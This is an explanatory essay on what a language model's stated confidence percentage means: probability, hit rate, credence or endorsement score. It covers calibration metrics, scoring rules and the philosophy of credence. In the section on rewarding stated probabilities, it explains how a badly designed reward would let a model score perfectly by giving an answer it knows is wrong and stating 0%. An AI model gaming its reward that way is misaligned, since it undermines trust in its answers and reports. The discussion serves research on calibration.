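# Is a Language Model's Stated Percentage a Probability or a Strength-of-Endorsement Score?

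## What a language model's stated percentage could mean

A language model can be prompted to attach a percentage to a claim, such as "80% sure" or "a 30% chance". Research papers usually call this stated percentage verbalized confidence. People use it to decide when to trust an answer and when an automated system should stop and consult a person. The percent sign suggests a probability, but a number between 0 and 100 can also be a success rate or a mark out of a hundred.

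Suppose a laboratory freezer failed overnight, and exactly one of three explanations is true: the compressor broke, the power went off, or somebody pulled the plug. In three separate conversations, a user gives the same model the same facts and asks how probable one explanation is, choosing a different explanation each time. The model answers 70% for the compressor, 60% for the power and 50% for the plug.

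The three percentages cannot all be probabilities from one distribution. When exactly one of three claims is true, their probabilities must sum to 100%, a rule known as additivity, but these sum to 180%. Any two of them already exceed 100%, and a fourth possible explanation would leave even less for these three. The numbers are unremarkable as ratings, though. A teacher marking three essays, each defending a different explanation, could reasonably give them 70, 60 and 50, because marks for separate essays don't have to sum to 100.

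The user could have asked about all three explanations at once and told the model to make the numbers sum to 100. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues used a similar format, which made the percentages more accurate on several sets of closed-ended questions, though a small model did worse with it on olympiad mathematics. But the instruction would make the numbers sum to 100 whether they were probabilities or strength-of-endorsement scores, just as a teacher can divide 100 marks among three essays without the marks being probabilities.

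### Three ways to get a number out of a model

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens: short words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks, digits. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out, the probability of a whole answer *y* of *T* tokens after a prompt *x* is a product:

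p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A model generates the digits of a stated percentage the same way it generates other text. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) gives the example of a written "95", where the "9" and the "5" each come from a distribution over alternative digits. So a model may write "70%" when the network gave the opening "7" a probability of only 0.4, with most of the rest on "8". That 0.4 is the probability of starting the number with "7", which is separate from the 70% the text states. A token probability of 70% can also belong to a word like "Yes" or "compressor", and readers don't see it unless software extracts it.

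The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. A prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model a question and its own answer, then asks for a score from 0 to 100. This works with any model that can follow the instruction.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. One method takes the probability of the answer itself, usually adjusted for length so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Another, called P(True), shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token "True".

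Neither version gives a single fixed number, because a token probability depends on all the text before the token. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. After the bare question, the answers' length-adjusted token probability averaged 0.149. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also requested a probability, it averaged 0.732. The order of the answers changed too, and in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset the change reversed which method looked better calibrated, token probabilities or stated percentages. (Calibration is the agreement between such numbers and the share of answers that turn out right.)

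Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the probability of one such model's final answer was near 0 early in the reasoning and near 1 later, with little in between. Across the models in the study, this change usually happened over a single sentence. By the time the answer appears, its token probability mostly shows that it follows from the reasoning, and an answer can follow from bad reasoning too. Token probabilities can also be unavailable for models that reason first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the documentation for one of the company's earlier flagship models, states that users can obtain them only with reasoning switched off.

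The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If it names the compressor as the cause in 14 of 20 runs, the sampling share of that answer is 70%. If the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then with more runs the share approaches the model's overall probability of giving that answer, however it is worded.

Researchers also combine the methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over the possible first decimal digits of a written confidence, weighting each digit by its token probability and treating it as the midpoint of its range, so "7" counts as 0.75. If the network assigns probability 0.5 to "7", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to "9", the result is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.82, although the most likely text begins "0.7".

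### Frequency, credence and endorsement

On the frequency reading, a stated 70% means that about 70 in 100 of the claims the model gives that percentage turn out true. This proportion, the hit rate, describes a class of claims, so it doesn't apply to a single case such as one broken freezer, but it does constrain averages. Suppose someone gives the model many sets of three rival claims, with exactly one true claim in each set. If the model's percentages match the hit rates on those claims, they must add up to 100 per set on average, even if one set totals 90 and another 115.

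A credence is a degree of belief in a single proposition, here that this compressor broke last night. On the usual philosophical account, credences are rational only if they obey the axioms of probability. The essay *What's this probability you're reporting?* argues for using credences rather than vaguer numbers, such as a probability "according to my model". People can use theories of betting, pooling opinions and disagreement to decide what to do with a credence, whereas the vaguer number may not refer to anything definite.

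An endorsement score rates how strongly a speaker accepts a claim. These scores need not obey the probability axioms, so three rival claims can all score high. A speaker who gives a claim a high score should also act on it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated percentages were better at predicting whether a model would later commit to its answer than whether the answer was right.

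| Reading | Rival claims, exactly one true | New evidence | Bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Percentages sum to 100 on average over many sets | The percentage moves to the hit rate among claims with evidence of that kind | Bets at the stated odds break even in the long run |
| Credence | Percentages sum to 100 in every set | The percentage moves to the claim's old probability given the evidence (conditionalization) | For a 70% claim, the model pays up to 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true |
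| Endorsement score | Percentages may have any sum | The percentage rises with support and falls with objections, by no fixed amount | The model backs higher-rated claims first, at no particular odds |

The credence row describes a rational believer. A model could have credences and handle them badly, so a failed test does not by itself rule out the credence reading.

### Ranking claims and measuring their probability

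An ordinal scale shows only the order of the things it ranks. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness puts topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but the difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is far larger than the difference between topaz and corundum. On a probability scale, distances and sums are also meaningful, and a claim at 80% is twice as likely as one at 40%.

If the three freezer percentages are ordinal scores, their sum has no meaning because only their order matters. Squaring 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 keeps the order but lowers the sum from 1.8 to 1.10, and cubing them lowers it to 0.68. Dividing each by 1.8 gives 39%, 33% and 28%, which sum to 100% and look like probabilities, but on an ordinal scale there is no reason to prefer this to squaring, which also preserves the order.

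Much research measures only how well the scores rank answers. The usual statistic, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that AUROC stays the same if a model inflates all its scores by the same amount. A high AUROC is therefore compatible with any of the three readings.

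*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) shows that a model's stated percentages can be useful for ranking its answers but still be poor estimates of the probability that each is right. The six models had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, so their percentages did carry information about which answers were right. But no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. That is serviceable as a top grade, but as a probability 100 would mean certainty, and about one in five of these answers was wrong. The bunching also limits how useful the ranking is. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) finds that stated percentages rank cases surprisingly well but are too coarse for setting a precise cut-off.

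The prompts may be part of the problem. The one in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* labels 0 "completely unsure" and 100 "absolutely certain". On a probability scale, 0 means the claim is certainly false, and a person with no idea about a yes-or-no question should write 50. The labels describe a rating of conviction, yet the paper divides the reply by 100 and uses it as a confidence between 0 and 1. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests prompts that request a "probability" or a "confidence", on scales that include 0 to 10, and treats them as variants of one question, although they are different questions if the wording changes what the model reports.

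### The chance of an event and confidence in an answer

"How likely is this event?" and "How confident are you in your own answer?" can have different correct replies. Suppose the evidence supports 50% for the broken compressor, 30% for the power cut and 20% for the plug. A user asks whether somebody pulled the plug, and the model answers "No". The event has a probability of 20%, so the model should be 80% confident in its answer. If a spreadsheet records the number without the question, readers can't tell which of the two it is.

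Studies of model confidence mostly concern the model's own answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defines confidence as a model's estimate that its answer is correct. The definition comes from neuroscience, where Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs proposed in *Confidence and certainty* (2016) to use "confidence" for the probability that a decision or proposition is correct, and "certainty" for all other probability distributions that the brain encodes.

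The expected spread of percentages depends on whether they are probabilities of events or a model's confidence in its own answers. The probability of an event can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Confidence in one's own answer to a yes-or-no question should never be below 50%, because a model with 40% confidence in its answer would do better to give the opposite one. Many high percentages are therefore less suspicious when a model is rating its own answers than when it is rating a list balanced between true and false claims.

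The stated percentage can also depend on who gave the answer, even though the probability that the answer is correct does not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which models showed more confidence in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own output than when a user supplied the same answer.

### Which distribution a model should output

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that researchers who read token probabilities as the probabilities of events are confusing several distributions that need not match. Their example is a biased coin, which we can suppose lands heads 60% of the time.

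A model that continues text the way people write it should produce "heads" in a sentence about a coin flip as often as people would write "heads" there. That rate depends on writing habits as well as on how coins land, and models lean towards heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. Similarly, models trained on text tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

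A model whose job is to predict the toss should instead put a token probability of 1 on "heads". It is then right 60% of the time. If it answers "heads" on 60% of occasions and "tails" on the rest, it is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Only a user who wants the probability of the event itself needs the 60% figure.

Different stages of training favour different members of this set. In pretraining, developers fit the network to the distribution of a huge body of text. They then train it on examples of helpful replies and, commonly, reward it for good ones. Each reward is for a single reply, so the network maximizes its expected reward by putting all its probability on the best one. Only a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model limits this. On this account, training should produce results such as a token probability of 0.95 on an answer with a 60% chance of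 being right, and Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to treat the gap as a failure of calibration. The argument also applies to P(True), since a judge that maximizes accuracy should answer "True" every time a claim is more likely true than false.

Wagner and Abend propose having the model write out the probability, which they call second-order prediction. If the question is "What is the probability of heads?", the accurate reply is "60%", so the model can be right and express doubt in the same answer. It still needs a correct estimate. Wagner and Abend concede that current models often write poorly calibrated numbers and that listing probabilities becomes impractical for long outputs such as stories, but they think better training can fix both problems. A conference abstract of their paper, *Position*, calls the method the only theoretically sound one, while the full text also allows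 for a separately trained probability estimator.

Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) says token probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they come directly from the distribution the model has learned and do not rely on the model's ability to report its own uncertainty. Token probabilities do give more direct access to that distribution, but it remains an open question whether the distribution describes how likely an event is, such as a coin landing heads, or how likely a sentence about that event is.

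The experimental evidence is less favorable to written percentages than Wagner and Abend's theory is. In the four models that Kumaran studied, token probabilities, after a correction for calibration, tracked whether answers were right more closely than written percentages did. Wagner and Abend's argument is about what a model should write when someone asks for a probability, but a model can write "70%" without having learned to answer that way.

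## The percentage as a frequency, and what calibration shows

A language model's stated percentage could track at least three different frequencies. Suppose the model in the freezer example writes 90% for the broken compressor. That could match how often people who write about dead freezers blame the compressor, how often the model names the compressor when run repeatedly (say, in 18 of 20 runs), or how often the compressor is the real cause in cases with the same facts. The user can judge how far to trust the answer only from the last frequency, which can differ a lot from the other two. For example, people may post about compressor repairs but seldom about plugs they knocked out themselves.

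### How often the answer appears in text

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested whether models are more confident in answers that people write about a lot. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They had no access to the training data, so they instead counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers about songs, confidence had a rank correlation of 0.66 with this count, after controlling separately for the popularity of the song and of the performer. The correlation was 0.50 for films and only 0.04 for birthplaces, where few articles mention both the player and the city.

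The confidence in that study is a token probability, and a stated percentage may arise differently. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) examined stated numbers in models with public training data. For each question they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence and the model's reply. They then estimated which documents had more influence on the stated confidence, by comparing how each document and the model's own output would change the network in training. In OLMo2-7B, documents about the subject had more influence 1.42 times as often as documents about confidence did. In the larger OLMo2-13B the ratio was 0.78, and Xia and colleagues suggest that this model may be imitating the way people express certainty. But the ratios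 barely changed, to 1.41 and 0.75, when they left the stated number out of the calculation, so the method reveals little about why a model writes 90% rather than 60%.

A stated percentage can also reflect which numbers are common in writing. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) analyzes frequencies in text and argues that biases in the training data help explain why stated confidence is poorly calibrated. If a model writes "95%" mainly because people often do, the number gives no information about the claim beside it.

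### How often the model gives the answer

There is little evidence that models can report their own sampling shares. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can describe the range of answers it would give to a question, including how likely each one is. Even reasoning models struggled, but the descriptions became faithful when the researchers sampled many answers and had a model summarize them. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is somewhat more favorable. It finds moderate agreement between reasoning models' wording and estimates of their internal confidence, though the result depends heavily on which estimate the researchers use.

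Even if a stated percentage matched how often a model gives an answer, it could differ from how often such answers are correct, because the model can make the same mistake every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an audit by Ding of 265,000 samples, with 50 per question. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed. Some of the agreement came from a preference for particular option letters, since shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of GPQA cases for every person who ran the test. A few of those questions may have faulty answer keys,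 but more sampling would not have exposed the errors on the others.

Stated percentages sometimes predict correctness better than agreement among repeated answers does. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further answers had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. Three extra answers give only a coarse measure of agreement, and the models made only nine and eight errors. Still, the stated percentages contained information about correctness that was not in the extra answers, so they were not just a rough count of repeated answers.

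### Scoring ten claims

To compare stated percentages with hit rates, researchers need many claims whose truth they can check. Suppose a model assigns 90% to each of five claims, and four are true. It assigns 60% to each of another five, and two are true.

Calibration error, usually called expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between the stated percentage and the hit rate. The model wrote 90% where the hit rate was 80%, and 60% where it was 40%, so the gaps are 10 and 20 points. Each group holds half the claims, which makes the calibration error 15 points, or 0.15. When a model uses many different percentages, researchers first sort the claims into bins, such as 90% to 100%, and the result depends partly on the bins they choose.

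The Brier score is the average squared difference between the percentage, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A claim at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is true and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is false. At 60% the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The model's score is therefore

(4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225

and a lower score is better.

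Discrimination depends only on how the percentages rank the claims. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a true claim with a false one. The true claim has a higher percentage in 12 pairs, the same percentage in 10 and a lower percentage in 2. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71.

| Percentages for the ten claims | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five and 60% for five, as the model wrote them | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
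| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% in place of each 90%, 40% in place of each 60% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

### Rewarding a model for stating a probability

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the actual probability. The Brier score is proper. If a claim is true with probability *p* and the model states *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

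The last term does not depend on what the model states, and the squared gap is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*. The plain difference between percentage and outcome lacks this property. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, a model that states 70% has an expected difference of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A model that states 100% has an expected difference of 0.30, so training on plain differences would teach a model to exaggerate.

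For several years, researchers have trained models to state how often they are right. In 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a proper scoring rule to the training of a reasoning model. Such training usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. They subtracted from this reward the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. A model that states the true chance *p* that its answer is right then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Its expected reward is highest when it gives the answer most likely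 to be right and states that answer's true chance of being right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier part alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0%. Replacing the Brier part with the logarithmic score, which is also proper, can again make deliberate errors the better choice because logarithmic penalties have no upper limit. A model that gives an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, and states 50%, has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberate error stated at 0% gets exactly 0.

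Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from some questions. The calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before either kind of training, 0.46 after ordinary training, and 0.21 after training with the new reward.

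The best number under this reward is a probability, but the experiment doesn't show what it is the probability of. Once a model has given an answer, the answer is either right or wrong. The *p* in the formula can be the hit rate among questions the model can't tell apart, or the model's own uncertainty about the question at hand. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't distinguish between the two.

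### Calibration without probability

The second row of the table shows why good calibration is weak evidence on its own. A program that prints 60% beside every claim without reading them is perfectly calibrated whenever 60% of the claims are true. Its Brier score is only slightly worse than the model's.

In a standard decomposition, the Brier score equals a calibration term, minus a resolution term, plus a term that depends only on the share of claims that are true. Resolution measures how far the groups' hit rates lie from the overall hit rate. In the example, 80% and 40% both lie 20 points from 60%, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04, and the Brier score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. The constant's calibration and resolution terms are both zero, so its score is 0.24.

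In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a milder version of the constant in real models. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics questions, using 500 questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and set. They compared each model's stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers and with a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree.

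All three measures were available for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, at 0.037, against 0.050 for the probe and 0.070 for agreement. But agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, 0.064 against 0.032, and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. A constant 28% would have scored 0.202. Stated confidence stayed close to the average hit rate, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never rose above 50%. The models stated their confidence by choosing from five labels between "no idea" and "certain", which the researchers converted to probabilities and calibrated.

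That conversion works for any rating, and would work equally well if the model had written "A" and "B", or three stars and two. In the third row of the table, a lookup table replaces 90% with 80% and 60% with 40%, which removes the calibration error and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The corrected number is a hit rate, but it came from whoever checked the claims and built the lookup table, while the model supplied only a ranking.

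A lookup table can also fail on new questions. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, built one for Qwen3-14B using isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from stated percentages to hit rates. On trivia questions, the calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.013 and the AUROC stayed at 0.825. On three other sets of factual questions, where the model's average accuracy was 26%, compared with 73% on trivia, the same table left an error of 0.274. That was half the error of the raw percentages, but a stated 90 was correct less often on these harder questions than on trivia.

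### Raw percentages on unfamiliar questions

The failure of lookup tables on new questions suggests a better test, which is whether a model's raw percentages match its hit rates on several unfamiliar kinds of question with different levels of difficulty. Neither a constant nor a correction made for one dataset could explain such a match. An essay marker's 70s would be unlikely to turn out right 70% of the time in every subject by accident. Such calibration is some evidence that the model is stating probabilities, though it could also have learned a very general conversion from ratings to hit rates during training.

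ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, came close to this test. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They gave the questions to 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and scored the raw percentages. Random guessing at a stated 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and five models did worse than the guessing baseline.

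A model can earn a low Brier score just by being right often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so stating 82.7% for every question would have scored about 0.143. Its actual percentages scored better than that, so they separated right answers from wrong ones to some degree. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 far too readily in Dai and Wang's study, so good results on one set of questions don't guarantee good results on another.

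On the unknowable questions, models tended to write 25%, which the scale defined as the value for a random guess. This looks like a probability, since a person rating their conviction in a blind guess would probably write something near zero, but a model could take the number from the scale without estimating anything. The 25% was also too low, because the models guessed right more than one time in four.

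Small models often fail the test before calibration becomes relevant because their percentages hardly vary, a problem called saturation. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and requested a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated percentages were 95 or higher, although five of the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Two models never gave a percentage below 50. A lookup table helps little here because it can't separate answers that have the same number. The AUROCs were between 0.527 and 0.683, and they depended on the few answers below the ceiling. The study used one short prompt and always took the model's most likely output, so a more elaborate prompt might produce more varied percentages.

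Training can end saturation without producing a scale of probabilities. In another experiment, reported in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained the small model Gemma 3 4B to state the share of ten sampled answers that were right. For 85% of the training questions, either all ten were right or none were. On new questions, the trained model wrote 5% for about half and 95% for nearly all the rest. It got 22% of the first group right and 77% of the second. AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but the two percentages worked as labels for "probably wrong" and "probably right".

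How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. The rank correlation between these numbers and the labels the same models chose for the same questions was only 0.13. If both were estimates of the same hit rate, they should at least have put the questions in a similar order. In a third version, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass earned nothing, so answering raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was above two-thirds. The models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90 or higher.

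### Whose hit rate

A percentage that tracks a hit rate could still track how often language models in general get such questions right, rather than how often this model does. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and collected yes-or-no replies rather than percentages. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones looked hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

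If models' judgements reflected their own strengths, then when one model predicted that it would answer correctly and another predicted that it wouldn't, the first should be right more often. This relationship was very weak. On the factual benchmark SQuAD, the average correlation was 0.037, and it vanished when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models often solved the problem before giving their judgement. In six of seven tests, the average judgement of all the models predicted one model's correctness better than 20 repeated judgements from that model. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.62 respectively.

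These results are compatible with a frequency reading, but the frequency would describe the question more than the model. A model of typical ability could be well calibrated just by judging how hard questions look. Its percentages would then be less useful to someone deciding which of two models to believe.

The class may also be too broad to separate rival answers from the same model. Xi and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's internal activity to predict whether each answer was right. The probe was well calibrated and good at identifying questions the model could answer, but its AUROC was only 0.65 when it compared right and wrong answers to the same question. A stated percentage based on such a signal could match how often the answers the model gives are right, and still be high for both the compressor and the plug.

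## The percentage as a credence

On the credence reading, a model that writes 70% for the broken compressor believes to degree 0.7 that this particular compressor broke, and the percentage reports that belief. A match between the model's percentages and its hit rates doesn't establish that the model has such a belief or that the percentage reports it. A lookup table can produce well-calibrated numbers even though it has no beliefs.

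### What a credence is

A credence function gives each proposition a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for certainty. A proposition is what a sentence asserts, so "the compressor broke" and its French translation express the same proposition and should get the same number. Probabilism is the requirement that credences obey the probability axioms. No credence can be below 0, a claim that must be true gets 1, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of their separate credences. Philosophers disagree about what these numbers describe.

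Mentalists hold that a credence is a real state of mind with a certain strength. Together with desires, it causes behavior, such as ordering a new compressor before the repairer arrives.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, writing in the 1920s and 1930s, tied credences to bets. In the simplest version, a person's credence in a claim is the highest price, in dollars, that they would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Someone whose prices break the probability axioms will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, a result called the Dutch book theorem. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes Leonard Savage's later version, which starts from preferences among actions. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, exactly one credence function represents the agent as maximizing expected utility. Behaviorists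 treat that function as a summary of the agent's choices rather than a cause of them.

A third account treats a credence as a thought about a probability. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) defends a version in which the probability is the degree to which the evidence supports a claim. This fits written percentages well, since "there is a 70% chance that the compressor broke" is itself a claim about a probability. The usual counterexample concerns Amy, who knows that her package has arrived if and only if the largest known prime number ends in 1 or 3. She knows the formula for the number, so her evidence settles whether the package has arrived, but she hasn't done the calculation. Since the number must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, her credence is 0.5, yet she believes that the probability on her evidence is either 0 or 1. Lennertz replies that Amy accepts the 50% without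 believing it. She takes it for granted when deciding whether to send a neighbor to look, much as an engineer can use Newton's laws while believing Einstein's.

Interpretationists, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behavior as a whole, whatever its internal workings. They trace the view to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, since carrying an umbrella is a sign of believing in rain only in someone who wants to stay dry. On this view, a single written percentage is weak evidence of a credence, because many combinations of beliefs and goals could lead a system to write it.

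### Whether researchers mean it literally

Keeling and Street defend three claims about the credences that researchers attribute to language models. The first is that the attributions are literal. When researchers say that a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they appear to describe a fact about the model, and they support the statement with measurements.

Keeling and Street then argue against two non-literal readings. They argue that the statement isn't shorthand for a token probability, because the attributed confidence is about who directed a film, not which word comes next. They also argue against the reading that researchers merely want useful numbers, whether or not the numbers reflect a belief, because many researchers say they want honest models, and a model is honest about its confidence only if it has some. Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to state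 calibrated confidence, warned that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

The best objection is that "belief" and "credence" are technical terms for a probability distribution. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) imagines a speaker who mentions a model's beliefs and, when people object, readily offers "probability distribution" instead. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's confidence as its credence that an answer is correct, then tests whether the observed numbers fit any coherent credence function. The test works equally well if the function is only a mathematical object, so the choice of word may matter little. Keeling and Street allow for some non-literal uses, and their argument is most convincing for research on honesty, whereas most studies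 of calibration could drop the word "credence" without losing anything.

### Whether models have credences

Keeling and Street's second claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They use "credence" to mean the same kind of mental state that people have, with the same role in causing behavior. Their claim assumes that a state is a credence because of its function, and that a computer can perform that function. They set aside what models say about themselves, because a system trained to imitate human writing might report credences without having any.

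The main argument that language models have credences is an inference to the best explanation. A model can move through a simulated space using text commands and then describe the layout, and having degrees of confidence about the layout would explain how it does this. Probes of a model's internal activations can also predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. But Keeling and Street point out that statistical patterns in language might explain the navigation, and that the probes would also work if the network had desires that happened to correlate with truth. Even if a model has belief-like states, those states might not come in degrees.

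A skeptic can also object that a thing can carry information without believing anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that tracks in snow carry information about wildlife, but the snow doesn't know about the animals. At the other extreme is Cappelen and Dever's view, reported in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), that models answer questions and that answering a question presupposes beliefs.

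Newer experiments give some support to the idea that language models have graded internal confidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's scores for possible answers behave like a measure of evidence or just a preference for one answer. In one task, a model judged which of two patches had more contrast. The researchers varied irrelevant details of the image while keeping the contrast fixed, and recorded the difference between the model's scores for the two answers.

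If the difference measures evidence, the model should be right more often when the difference is larger, even among equally hard images. As images get easier, the difference should grow on right answers but shrink on wrong ones, because a model misjudges an easy image only when misleading details push the evidence just past the midpoint. Qwen 2.5 7B showed both patterns in all three visual tasks. In the contrast task, the slope of the difference as images got easier was +8.08 on right answers and −1.11 on wrong ones. When models could decline to answer, they withheld their low-confidence answers, and accuracy on the rest rose close to 100%.

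These results make a pure preference score a less likely explanation, at least in simple perceptual and memory tasks. In complex visual reasoning, the difference still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared. The same test is also hard to run on the claims for which people usually want a percentage, because nobody knows how to set the strength of evidence about, for example, a broken freezer as precisely as the contrast of a patch.

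### Whether the measurements find them

The third claim is that even if models have credences, attributions of credence to them could be generally false, because the measurements may not track those credences. The measurements Keeling and Street examine are stated percentages, sampling shares and token probabilities.

A program usually picks each token at random, weighted by its probability, so a model with one fixed credence could write 70% in one run and 80% in the next. How often each answer appears also depends on a setting called temperature, which divides the network's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose the only options are "Yes", with a score of 2, and "No", with a score of 1. "Yes" gets a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.62 at 2. The model's credence presumably doesn't change when the user changes the temperature. Keeling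 and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and excluding no tokens from sampling. That removes the distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies match credences.

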